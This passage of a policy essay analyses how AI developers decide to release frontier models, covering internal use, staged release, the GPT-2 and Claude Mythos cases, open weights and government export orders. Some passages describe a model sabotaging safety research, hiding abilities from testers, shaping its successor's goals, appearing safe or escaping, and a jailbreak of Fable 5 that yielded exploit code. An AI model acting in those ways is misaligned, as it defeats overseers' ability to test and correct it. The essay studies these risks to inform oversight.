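The most important internal use is AI research. A model can code and run experiments, analyse the results and help train its successor. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

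METR had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how the company's use of AI affected its progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The technology blog Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80% of the increase probably due to Anthropic's use of AI. The blog also says Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate is therefore uncertain, and improvement on well-specified tasks may not carry over to less clearly defined work.

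Internal use matters to the argument for waiting because deciding later not to release a model doesn't undo the work it has already done. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model for three months to write training code and design tests for the next one. If the company then decides that the first model is too dangerous to release, the second will still have been built partly with its work. If the first model had a hidden tendency to sabotage safety research, the company would need to check three months of the model's work, perhaps with tests it had helped to write.

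Faster research also leaves less time for later decisions. A company that plans to spend three months examining each model may have the next one ready before it finishes examining the current one.

### The gap between insiders and everyone else

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, argues that companies and governments should not delay a model's public release unless they also slow its development and internal use.

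The main concern is that an AI system could take over, either for its own purposes or on behalf of a small group of people. In this scenario, a company uses a model that can automate AI research to build a more capable successor, and the model can shape the successor's goals. If those goals are bad, examining the successor before its public release may come too late. It may be able to appear safe, influence the politics of the release decision, or escape. The company will also be under pressure to release it because it will be extremely useful. On this argument, people who want to prevent a takeover should intervene when the company first hands its research over to a model.

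Delaying only the public version has drawbacks too. The public and most of government go on judging AI by older models while a few companies see what the newest ones can do. Those companies also gain power over everyone else. Outside researchers can't study the best models or use them to work on safety. The author thinks that giving access only to a few selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release, because broad use reveals more about a model and makes more people aware of it. Sutskever similarly said that people have to see powerful AI to understand it. The author even suggests that if a model can nearly automate AI research, companies should release it to the public before they use it for their own research.

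Delaying public release of the first models that could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the danger of misuse in the short term. Over one to five years, the effect is unclear, because public use teaches people about the risks and gives more defenders access to the model. The effect may also depend on the type of danger. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but it is easier to make a model refuse dangerous biology requests without getting in defenders' way.

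These concessions matter more than a reader would expect from the essay's title. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a company can't learn from the first serious misuse and correct its mistake. For such a model, a large gap between insiders and the public may be justified despite its drawbacks, at least until the protections work.

A good reply to the argument about takeover is that publicly releasing a model lets competitors use it for their own AI research or train their models on its output. More companies would then reach the dangerous stage, and sooner. The author accepts that this may be the biggest drawback of public release, but thinks the benefits probably outweigh it and notes that a company can try to block the use of its model for advanced AI research.

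The reply is stronger than the author allows, because a lead often makes it possible for a company to slow down. In one situation, for instance, Anthropic's current policy promises a delay only if no competitor is close. If the company released each model quickly, its lead would shrink and that promise would apply less often. Public release would keep outsiders better informed, but it would also make competition between companies closer.

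Both sides could accept slowing internal use as well as public release, which narrows the gap without helping competitors. The author recommends this, and Anthropic has done some of it. Dario Amodei wrote in his November essay, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), that the company had delayed "full internal deployment" of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. But a company that also limits internal use loses the model's help with research as well as the revenue from selling it.

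### How much time and access testers get

Waiting for test results helps only if testers have enough time to produce them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines the access that companies give outside testers. Some testers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. Testers have had more time in recent evaluations than in earlier ones, but they still typically get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

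The researchers also proposed three levels of access, to make it easier for companies and testers to say what they have agreed.

| Level | What outside testers get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They can send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | They also get limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its answers, and substantial information | A model that is significantly more capable |
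| AL3 | They get full access to the internals, can train the model further, and receive comprehensive information | A very large improvement, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Under the argument for waiting, the release decision depends on the test results, so this scheme calls for AL3 access. But outside testers often get only AL1 access. If they can't train the model further, they can't use the best-known method for recovering abilities the model is hiding. Without information about the company's own tests, they may also repeat its work and miss the same problems.

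Giving testers more access can also put the company at risk, because a tester could leak valuable research or misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Longer tests also take up staff time and can delay a launch.

A short deadline limits what even a competent test can show. Suppose one attempt at a hacking task takes a model a full day and the testers can run 20 attempts at once. In five days they can make 100 attempts, and if all of them fail, they can rule out a success rate above about 3%. In twenty days they could make 400 attempts, and if all of those failed, they could rule out a rate above 1%. In practice, setting up the test and fixing bugs could easily take most of the first week.

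Some evidence takes much longer to collect. A laboratory trial with 153 participants tested whether AI helps biology novices. It ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then OpenAI had moved from the models before GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex. The results were evidence about the models the participants had used, but a company deciding whether to release a new model in February had to guess how far they still applied. For comparison, AISI estimated that February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have more than tripled between June and February.

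A trial like this is hard to speed up because people need weeks to learn laboratory techniques and biological materials take time to grow. A company could wait for the results before releasing each model, but that would delay the release by many months. It could instead use a completed trial as a baseline and add a margin for improvements since then, but it would again be relying on a forecast.

The same problem arises after an accident. METR said that a full outside investigation of an incident like the one at Hugging Face, including the incident's causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's investigation lasted six days and did not cover the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days after METR published the findings.

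### Competition and money already spent

A company that has enough time and good test results still has to be willing to act on those results. By then it has paid for the model, which changes how releasing it compares with giving it up.

Suppose a model would cost $500 million to train and bring in $600 million in later profit. Before training, the company can expect a net gain of $100 million, so if it counts harm to other people as a cost, an expected harm of more than $100 million is enough reason to abandon the project. After training, the $500 million is spent whether or not the company releases the model. Refusing to release it would now forgo the whole $600 million, so the expected harm would have to be six times as large to justify refusal.

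The company in this example is right to ignore money it can't recover, and if the expected harm is $300 million, releasing the model is better than shelving it. But not building the model would have been better still. A company that considers the harm only after training will sometimes release models that it should never have started. People are also often reluctant to admit that they have wasted money, which makes it even harder to decide against release.

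Companies lose more by delaying a release when competition is strong. Reuters reports that OpenAI greatly sped up its checks on new models over the last few years as competition intensified. Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is "very substantial". According to Tech Trenches, he also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back.

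Anthropic went public in November, and its prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The shares rose on 30 November, but this is little evidence of how investors view that risk, because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, as Tech Trenches points out. Nobody yet knows how shareholders would respond to a delay that cost Anthropic a year of sales.

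Companies have nevertheless shown that they can accept some delay. OpenAI paused training in August and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic held back Mythos and other models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were slowing some of their work but that "neither is stopping", which is still a fair description. Most of these decisions postponed a release or a training run by weeks or months, but the argument for waiting also requires a company to be able to decide never to release a finished model.

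Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it believed it could not do so safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it was unsafe to continue. A promise to stop is worth little if nobody has said what evidence would trigger it, especially when the people judging that evidence have a valuable model ready to sell.

### Moving decisions earlier

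If testing a model can do harm, and deciding not to release it gets harder after training, a developer can make some of its decisions earlier. Anthropic announced several such steps on 30 November 2026.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. The timing is sensible because there were no weights to steal yet, and Anthropic was under less pressure to go ahead before it had spent the money for the run.

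Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains any model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but it may use it for work on safety, alignment and security. The wait covers the point when a model first begins to influence its successors, which a rule about release would miss. It helps only if people use it to look for problems, and two weeks is a short time to find them. In the Hugging Face case, about ten weeks passed between the first message left by an agent in training and OpenAI's discovery of what its agents had done.

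Anthropic paused general releases at the usual point, after it had examined the models and found that its misuse filters were not yet good enough for them. Developers can make some decisions before that point and still make others after it.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the training delay. They never saw the original November date and won't see the run begin, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. But Anthropic still released products that were ready to sell, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

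The 14-day wait has the same weakness. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches found no commitment to have anyone verify the wait or to publish a record of how staff used the model. Even an honest company can find it difficult to separate safety work from other research, because a better method for making a model follow instructions could make it both safer and more useful.

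This criticism is a good reason not to treat the announcements as proof of restraint, but it doesn't show that the delays are useless. If Anthropic improves its security before training, the weights will be safer whether or not outsiders can confirm the dates. Verification matters more for competitors, who might slow down if they could be sure that Anthropic had done so.

Anthropic could make both steps much easier to check. Outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside the company, and Anthropic could ask them to record the planned start of each training run and inspect the logs of what staff did with a new model during its first 14 days. Amodei describes the evaluators' access as "employee-like". Mowshowitz says AI companies have not fully delivered on that promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property, and logs of unreleased research are what they would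 be most reluctant to share.

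## Releasing by degrees and learning after release

A developer that has made some decisions before training must still decide who gets the finished model. It can do this in steps. If it gives the model first to a hundred users, then to paying customers and finally to everyone, it makes three decisions, and makes the second and third knowing what happened at the previous step.

In the earlier worked example, a model that passes the imperfect test still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it to everyone at once is worth about 4.9. Suppose the developer starts with a limited release instead, which brings a tenth of the benefit if the model is safe or a tenth of the harm if it is dangerous. If three-quarters of dangerous models cause visible trouble during this step and the developer withdraws them, the release is worth about 8.2. Releasing in stages is then better unless the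 delay loses about a third or more of a safe model's benefit.

The gain disappears if the danger stays hidden or if the developer cannot withdraw the model. A developer that starts by publishing the weights gets 4.9 no matter how quickly it notices the danger.

Conventional risk management also treats release as a series of decisions. Ziosi and colleagues describe a loop in which a company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. If the risk is still too high, the company adds more safeguards, halts the release or recalls the model.

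### Forms of release

The usual scheme for comparing forms of release comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. She looked at how developers had released systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their methods in six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer has access
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, where people use the model through a website or app
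- access through an API
- downloadable models
- fully open systems, whose developers also publish the training data and code

More open forms of release let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but leave the developer with less control over it. Staged release differs from the other forms on this list because it is a schedule, which a company can combine with any of them.

A developer also has to choose whether to give anyone access or limit it to people the developer has approved, which Solaiman calls gating. The table applies her scheme to the forms of release that AI companies now use most.

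| Form of release | What the developer learns | What it can still withdraw | Who is exposed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | How skilled users do on real work, and the faults they report | Each partner's access | Partners, and other people if a partner leaks access |
| Limited functions | How people use the permitted functions and try to get round the limits | Any function, or all of them | The public, if the limits fail |
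| Paid interface | What customers build, and patterns of misuse across accounts | Accounts and features | Customers' own users, and targets of misuse |
| General release | Rare faults and uses that nobody expected | The whole model, though other businesses may depend on it | Everyone |
| Open weights | Only what users choose to report or publish | Almost nothing | Everyone, for as long as copies exist |

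People learn different things about a model depending on whether they use it through a website or an API. People with no technical background can use a website, but they can only type requests and read answers. An API lets researchers test a model systematically, and they sometimes learn things the developer hasn't published. For example, EleutherAI, an open research group, used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models. The developer can track who is using an API and limit how quickly they send requests.

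Selected partners may be reluctant to report bad news if the company can cut off their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, which would reduce this reluctance and bring in a wider range of testers. But the risk of a leak grows as more people get access, because partners can share a password or a screen, and a partner that holds the weights can copy them.

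A leak can turn a reversible step into an irreversible one. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers, intending to learn from that version before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, which left the company very little time to learn from it first.

There is no standard length for each step. Solaiman writes that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. AI companies now replace their best models every few months, so they will rarely have a full study of one model before they have to decide whether to release the next.

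### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI responded.

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time over nine months. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full model, in November. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not withdraw one after releasing it. But it could cancel the next release, and use the smaller models to gather evidence about what people might do with a larger one.

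During those months OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted much of the talk. It found no clear case of people sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. It acknowledged that it could not observe skilled criminal groups or governments, which were the most able to misuse the model.

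Four outside organisations studied the larger versions before OpenAI published them. Researchers at Cornell University picked out the most readable news stories GPT-2 had written and showed them to people. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. A follow-up study without the hand-picking found that the last increase in size made less difference than the one before. This helped inform the final decision because it suggested that publishing the largest model would add only a little to what people could already do.

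The Middlebury Institute fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The resulting models wrote text fairly consistent with each ideology, so the original worry had some basis.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy. Its flags would be less reliable in practice, because OpenAI tested it on equal numbers of human and machine texts, while most text online in 2019 came from people. Suppose 100 posts in 10,000 came from GPT-2 and the detector was wrong about 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. Solaiman and colleagues advised websites to look at other signs as well, such as how quickly an account posts.

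Some critics of the delay objected that other people could build the same thing. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that they could, while OpenAI was still holding back its largest version. A student in Munich who had planned to publish his own copy changed his mind after talking to researchers. The developers of GROVER, a model that wrote fake news, argued that releasing large models helps defenders, since a model that generates fake text can also learn to detect it. OpenAI replied that release also enables misuse. In its own experiments, a different kind of model was a better detector than GPT-2.

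In hindsight, the fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, writes that the model was harmless but the concern was highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what it had. The lack of visible misuse does not show whether the delay prevented any. Still, OpenAI lost little by waiting, and it gained research on detection and persuasion that it would not have had in February. OpenAI admitted that it had trouble weighing harms against benefits before publication and mostly could not find out how far other groups had got in copying its work.

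### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Seven years after OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of what that model might be able to do, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of something it had seen the model do.

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic therefore, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using it on 24 February. In testing, the model found zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, all without human help.

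Anthropic decided to give the model only to a small number of partners, who would use it for defence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, since Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks the policy covers remained low. Anthropic also reported that, late in its evaluation, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. It made the decision after examining a finished model, as Zuckerberg had recommended in 2024.

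The programme for partners, Project Glasswing, began in April. According to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*, the group included Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had missed millions of times. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, warned that such abilities might be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months.

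Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as rated.

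The partners also discovered that people could not repair flaws nearly as fast as the model could find them, a problem that no test of the model could have revealed. Of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, 75 had a fix by 22 May. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of fixes was low partly because the reports were new, and software makers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw.

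The problem continued into the autumn. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting two of the 442 Anthropic findings that had received an official public identifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, had analysed 34 reports from Anthropic, 19 of which did not describe a vulnerability. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave newer figures from Anthropic, with confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 flaws (about one in eight) in 680 open-source projects.

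These counts cover only open-source software, so they leave out repairs that companies made to their own code. They still support a serious criticism of the programme, because users are no safer when a flaw is found but not fixed. The low number of attacks is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the flaws mattered little or that attackers had not found them, which was the purpose of giving the model to defenders first. Responding to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but that reason for secrecy weakens as the flaws are fixed.

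### From Glasswing to the public

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that Anthropic had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company was offering a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Either Anthropic finished the work that week, or it accepted weaker safeguards than its earlier posts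 had led readers to expect. Outsiders could not tell which, because Anthropic had not named a test in those posts that the safeguards would have to pass.

Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. For Fable 5, separate programs called classifiers check each request for topics such as hacking, biology and chemistry. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the system can refuse a risky request or tell the user that it is passing the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it only to trusted partners. Their access was interrupted while US export controls applied.

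This arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for approved security teams and life scientists, while the public gets the same model under the name Fable 5.2. On one test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, so the safeguards reduced performance only slightly there. They presumably reduce it much more in the areas they are meant to block. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, so customers give up some privacy in exchange for access.

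OpenAI used a similar sequence when it gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first. Splitting one model into a public form and a restricted one, instead of withholding it completely, gives most users most of the benefit and lets the developer loosen or tighten the limits for each group as it learns more. This approach works only while the model stays on the developer's machines.

### Open weights

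Publishing the weights removes the option to correct a mistake and weakens most of the safeguards that might have prevented one. Anyone running a downloaded copy of Fable could leave out its classifiers, which are separate from the model, and could also train away the model's refusals.

Developers have tried to go further by making models forget dangerous knowledge, a technique called machine unlearning. Ziosi and colleagues report that current methods suppress harmful abilities in most situations, but that determined users can restore them with clever prompts or further training. Keeping the knowledge out of the training data seems to work better. Early evidence suggests that filtering can robustly prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it is less effective against simple tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is expensive and makes errors. Developers must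 also do it before training, so they cannot postpone the most durable safeguard for open weights.

How dangerous this is depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Solaiman found that up to 2022, developers generally released language models of fewer than six billion parameters openly, while large companies in particular tended to keep more powerful ones closed. This pattern implies that open models lag behind but does not show by how long.

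In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards. The forecast was not specific to open-weight models, so the first open model of this kind could come later. Anthropic had an interest in making its lead sound temporary, because that made Glasswing seem more urgent. The GPT-2 case gives the forecast some support, since students took only six months to copy a model that OpenAI was holding back. However, training a leading model now costs far more.

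Because open models lag behind closed ones, a careful developer of open models can treat other companies' experience as the early steps of its own release. By the time it has a model as capable as Mythos Preview, those companies will have spent months watching people use closed models of that level. If the closed models have caused serious trouble that only monitoring and withdrawing users' access could contain, the developer should not publish the weights. If they have caused little trouble, it has better evidence than any test could provide, though safeguards that an open model would not have may have prevented some of the trouble.

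The same lag limits how long defenders have to fix the flaws from Glasswing, because any left unfixed will become much more dangerous once a model that finds zero-days is available to download. The time gained by holding a model back is therefore useful only if people use it to make repairs. According to the November figures, they had fixed only a small share of the flaws they had found in open-source software.

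### The case against holding models back

In a September 2026 interview on the Sources podcast, Mark Zuckerberg criticized training advanced models without releasing them (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*). He said he worried much more about a few companies or people controlling something so capable than about wide access to it. He argued that safety comes from checks and balances, so if one AI can break into computer systems, everyone should have an AI to protect their own systems.

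His argument about defenders is strong. Glasswing reached about 200 organisations after its expansion, and Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands will probably need access to the most advanced security tools. A small hospital that no company invites into a programme runs the same flawed software as everyone else. Selecting partners by their importance to the world's infrastructure is sensible, but most defenders still have to wait for access.

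Giving everyone the tool at the same moment favors attackers, because they can use a newly found flaw within hours. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, which took two weeks on average in the early months of Glasswing, and then persuade users to install it. If the public had received Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers would have had that whole period to exploit the flaws. Zuckerberg's remedy fits better once defenders have worked through the backlog, or when flaws can be fixed as fast as they are found. Some of Glasswing's partners now have the model write fixes too, so this may happen.

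Another argument is that use reveals faults that tests miss. The Glasswing record supports this, since nobody discovered the shortage of people to fix flaws until the partners had the model, but 50 partners were enough to discover it. The programme also affected opinion outside the industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes Mythos Preview as the clearest example of evidence that had made AI's power and risks undeniable, and says policymakers had become more willing to act. Sutskever wanted people to see powerful AI so that they would understand it, and they apparently learned a good deal from watching a few organisations use it.

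Zuckerberg's strongest point is about power. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and data work while its partners used it for defence, and neither the public nor most competitors could use it at all. A company that decides alone who may use such a model has authority that nobody gave it, even if it uses that authority well.

But wide access does not necessarily solve this. Zuckerberg said in the same interview that Meta does not open-source everything, and it had kept Muse Spark's weights private. If hundreds of millions of people use a model through Meta's products, Meta still controls it and can change it or remove anyone's access. Publishing the weights would spread control as well as access, but Meta could then never correct a mistake. Zuckerberg's argument supports open weights more strongly than it supports what Meta has mostly been doing.

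### Which harms show up in time

Whether a developer should release early and learn from use depends on how soon the possible harm would appear and how serious it would be. Wrong answers, faulty code and clumsy spam show up within days and usually do little damage, so the developer can correct the model after release. A long delay would mainly deprive people of the benefits.

Other harms build up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues recount the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate conversations in which ChatGPT had given harmful advice. Developers mostly judge their models on short exchanges, where such a pattern would be hard to see. Releasing the model to selected partners for a month probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because security engineers don't use a model the way a lonely teenager does. General release can reveal such harm, but only after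 someone has suffered it, and only if the developer looks at how people fare over many months.

Hacking falls in between. A single attack may cost millions, but most attacks leave traces, people can repair the flaw, and the next attacker has to find another one. A staged release makes sense here as long as each step leaves enough time for repairs.

A staged release helps much less against a biological weapon, whose first use could be a catastrophe. In the example at the start, the limited release helped because a dangerous model did only a tenth of its harm before the developer withdrew it. If one user can do all the harm in a single act, a small first release lowers the chance that such a user gets access, but it doesn't warn the developer in time to prevent the harm, so the developer has to rely on tests, safeguards and careful selection of users.

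Anyone who distrusts early release because some harms give no warning should be uneasy about long secrecy, which can also concentrate power with little warning. A company's advantage from a model it keeps to itself grows over months, outsiders can barely see it, and it might be hard to reverse.

Selecting users also limits what a developer can learn from a staged release. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners because an attack on their software could do great harm, and they used the model for defence, so a few months without trouble among them was no evidence of what criminals would do with it. In the example, if none of the dangerous models causes visible trouble in the limited release, the value falls from 8.2 back to 4.9, the same as releasing to everyone at once. A developer that wants to know how well its safeguards resist attackers has to pay people to attack them, as Fortune reports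 Anthropic did extensively before it released Fable 5. That is another test before release, and it shows only what those attackers could do in the time they had.

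## Governments and outside bodies in the decision

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after deciding for itself that the model's safeguards were good enough for the public. Three days later, in the summer of 2026, a US government order led it to switch the model off. No law had required Anthropic to get permission before the release. The main laws on advanced models require developers to examine their models or disclose what they found, but leave the release decision to them. Governments have other powers over existing models, though, and the order showed AI companies how quickly a government could use them.

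### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the summary in AI Futures Notes, a developer that wants to put such a model on the EU market must notify the authorities, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and meet some cybersecurity requirements. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before the model is finished.

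Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company can put the model on the market without the Office's approval, but the European Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act is weaker on internal use, because most of its duties depend on putting a model on the market, but companies that sign the Code also agree to assess risks during development.

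California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. By the time a developer releases such a model to the public, it must have published a report on its assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the state does not approve or reject the model. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house.

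A company could therefore publish an accurate report describing a serious risk and release the model the same day, if its own safety framework allowed it. SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks its published framework. But Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks say little about which results would stop a release, so there is often nothing specific to enforce. The law may even discourage companies from making specific commitments, since they can be fined for breaking them.

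New York's RAISE Act has the same requirements before release, according to AI Futures Notes, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its audit law, SB 315, in early 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, regards them as transparency laws and treats a power to block releases as a further step.

Amodei also explains why Anthropic had not asked for more. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. It feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the worst risks. Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma as part of this difficulty. Anthropic planned to gather evidence through disclosure first and write binding rules when the risks were clearer, which applies the argument for waiting to legislation. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear,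 but he worried that the first official responses were at least a year behind them.

### The order on Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

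The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that the worry was that a jailbroken Fable would have Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic disputed this. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

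The government acted because a safeguard had been broken, while Anthropic asked how much an attacker would gain by breaking it. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers gained almost nothing, and the order took a popular product away from users over a risk that other models already posed. But most of the public detail about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make the product available again. The government was also dealing with a model that was three days old, and Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually.

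On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Department of Commerce, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

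Nobody had settled beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. With an agreed scale, the government could have given specific reasons for its order, and Anthropic could have challenged them.

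The government could withdraw the models this way only because Anthropic had not published their weights.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Before the general release of GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launching it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June.

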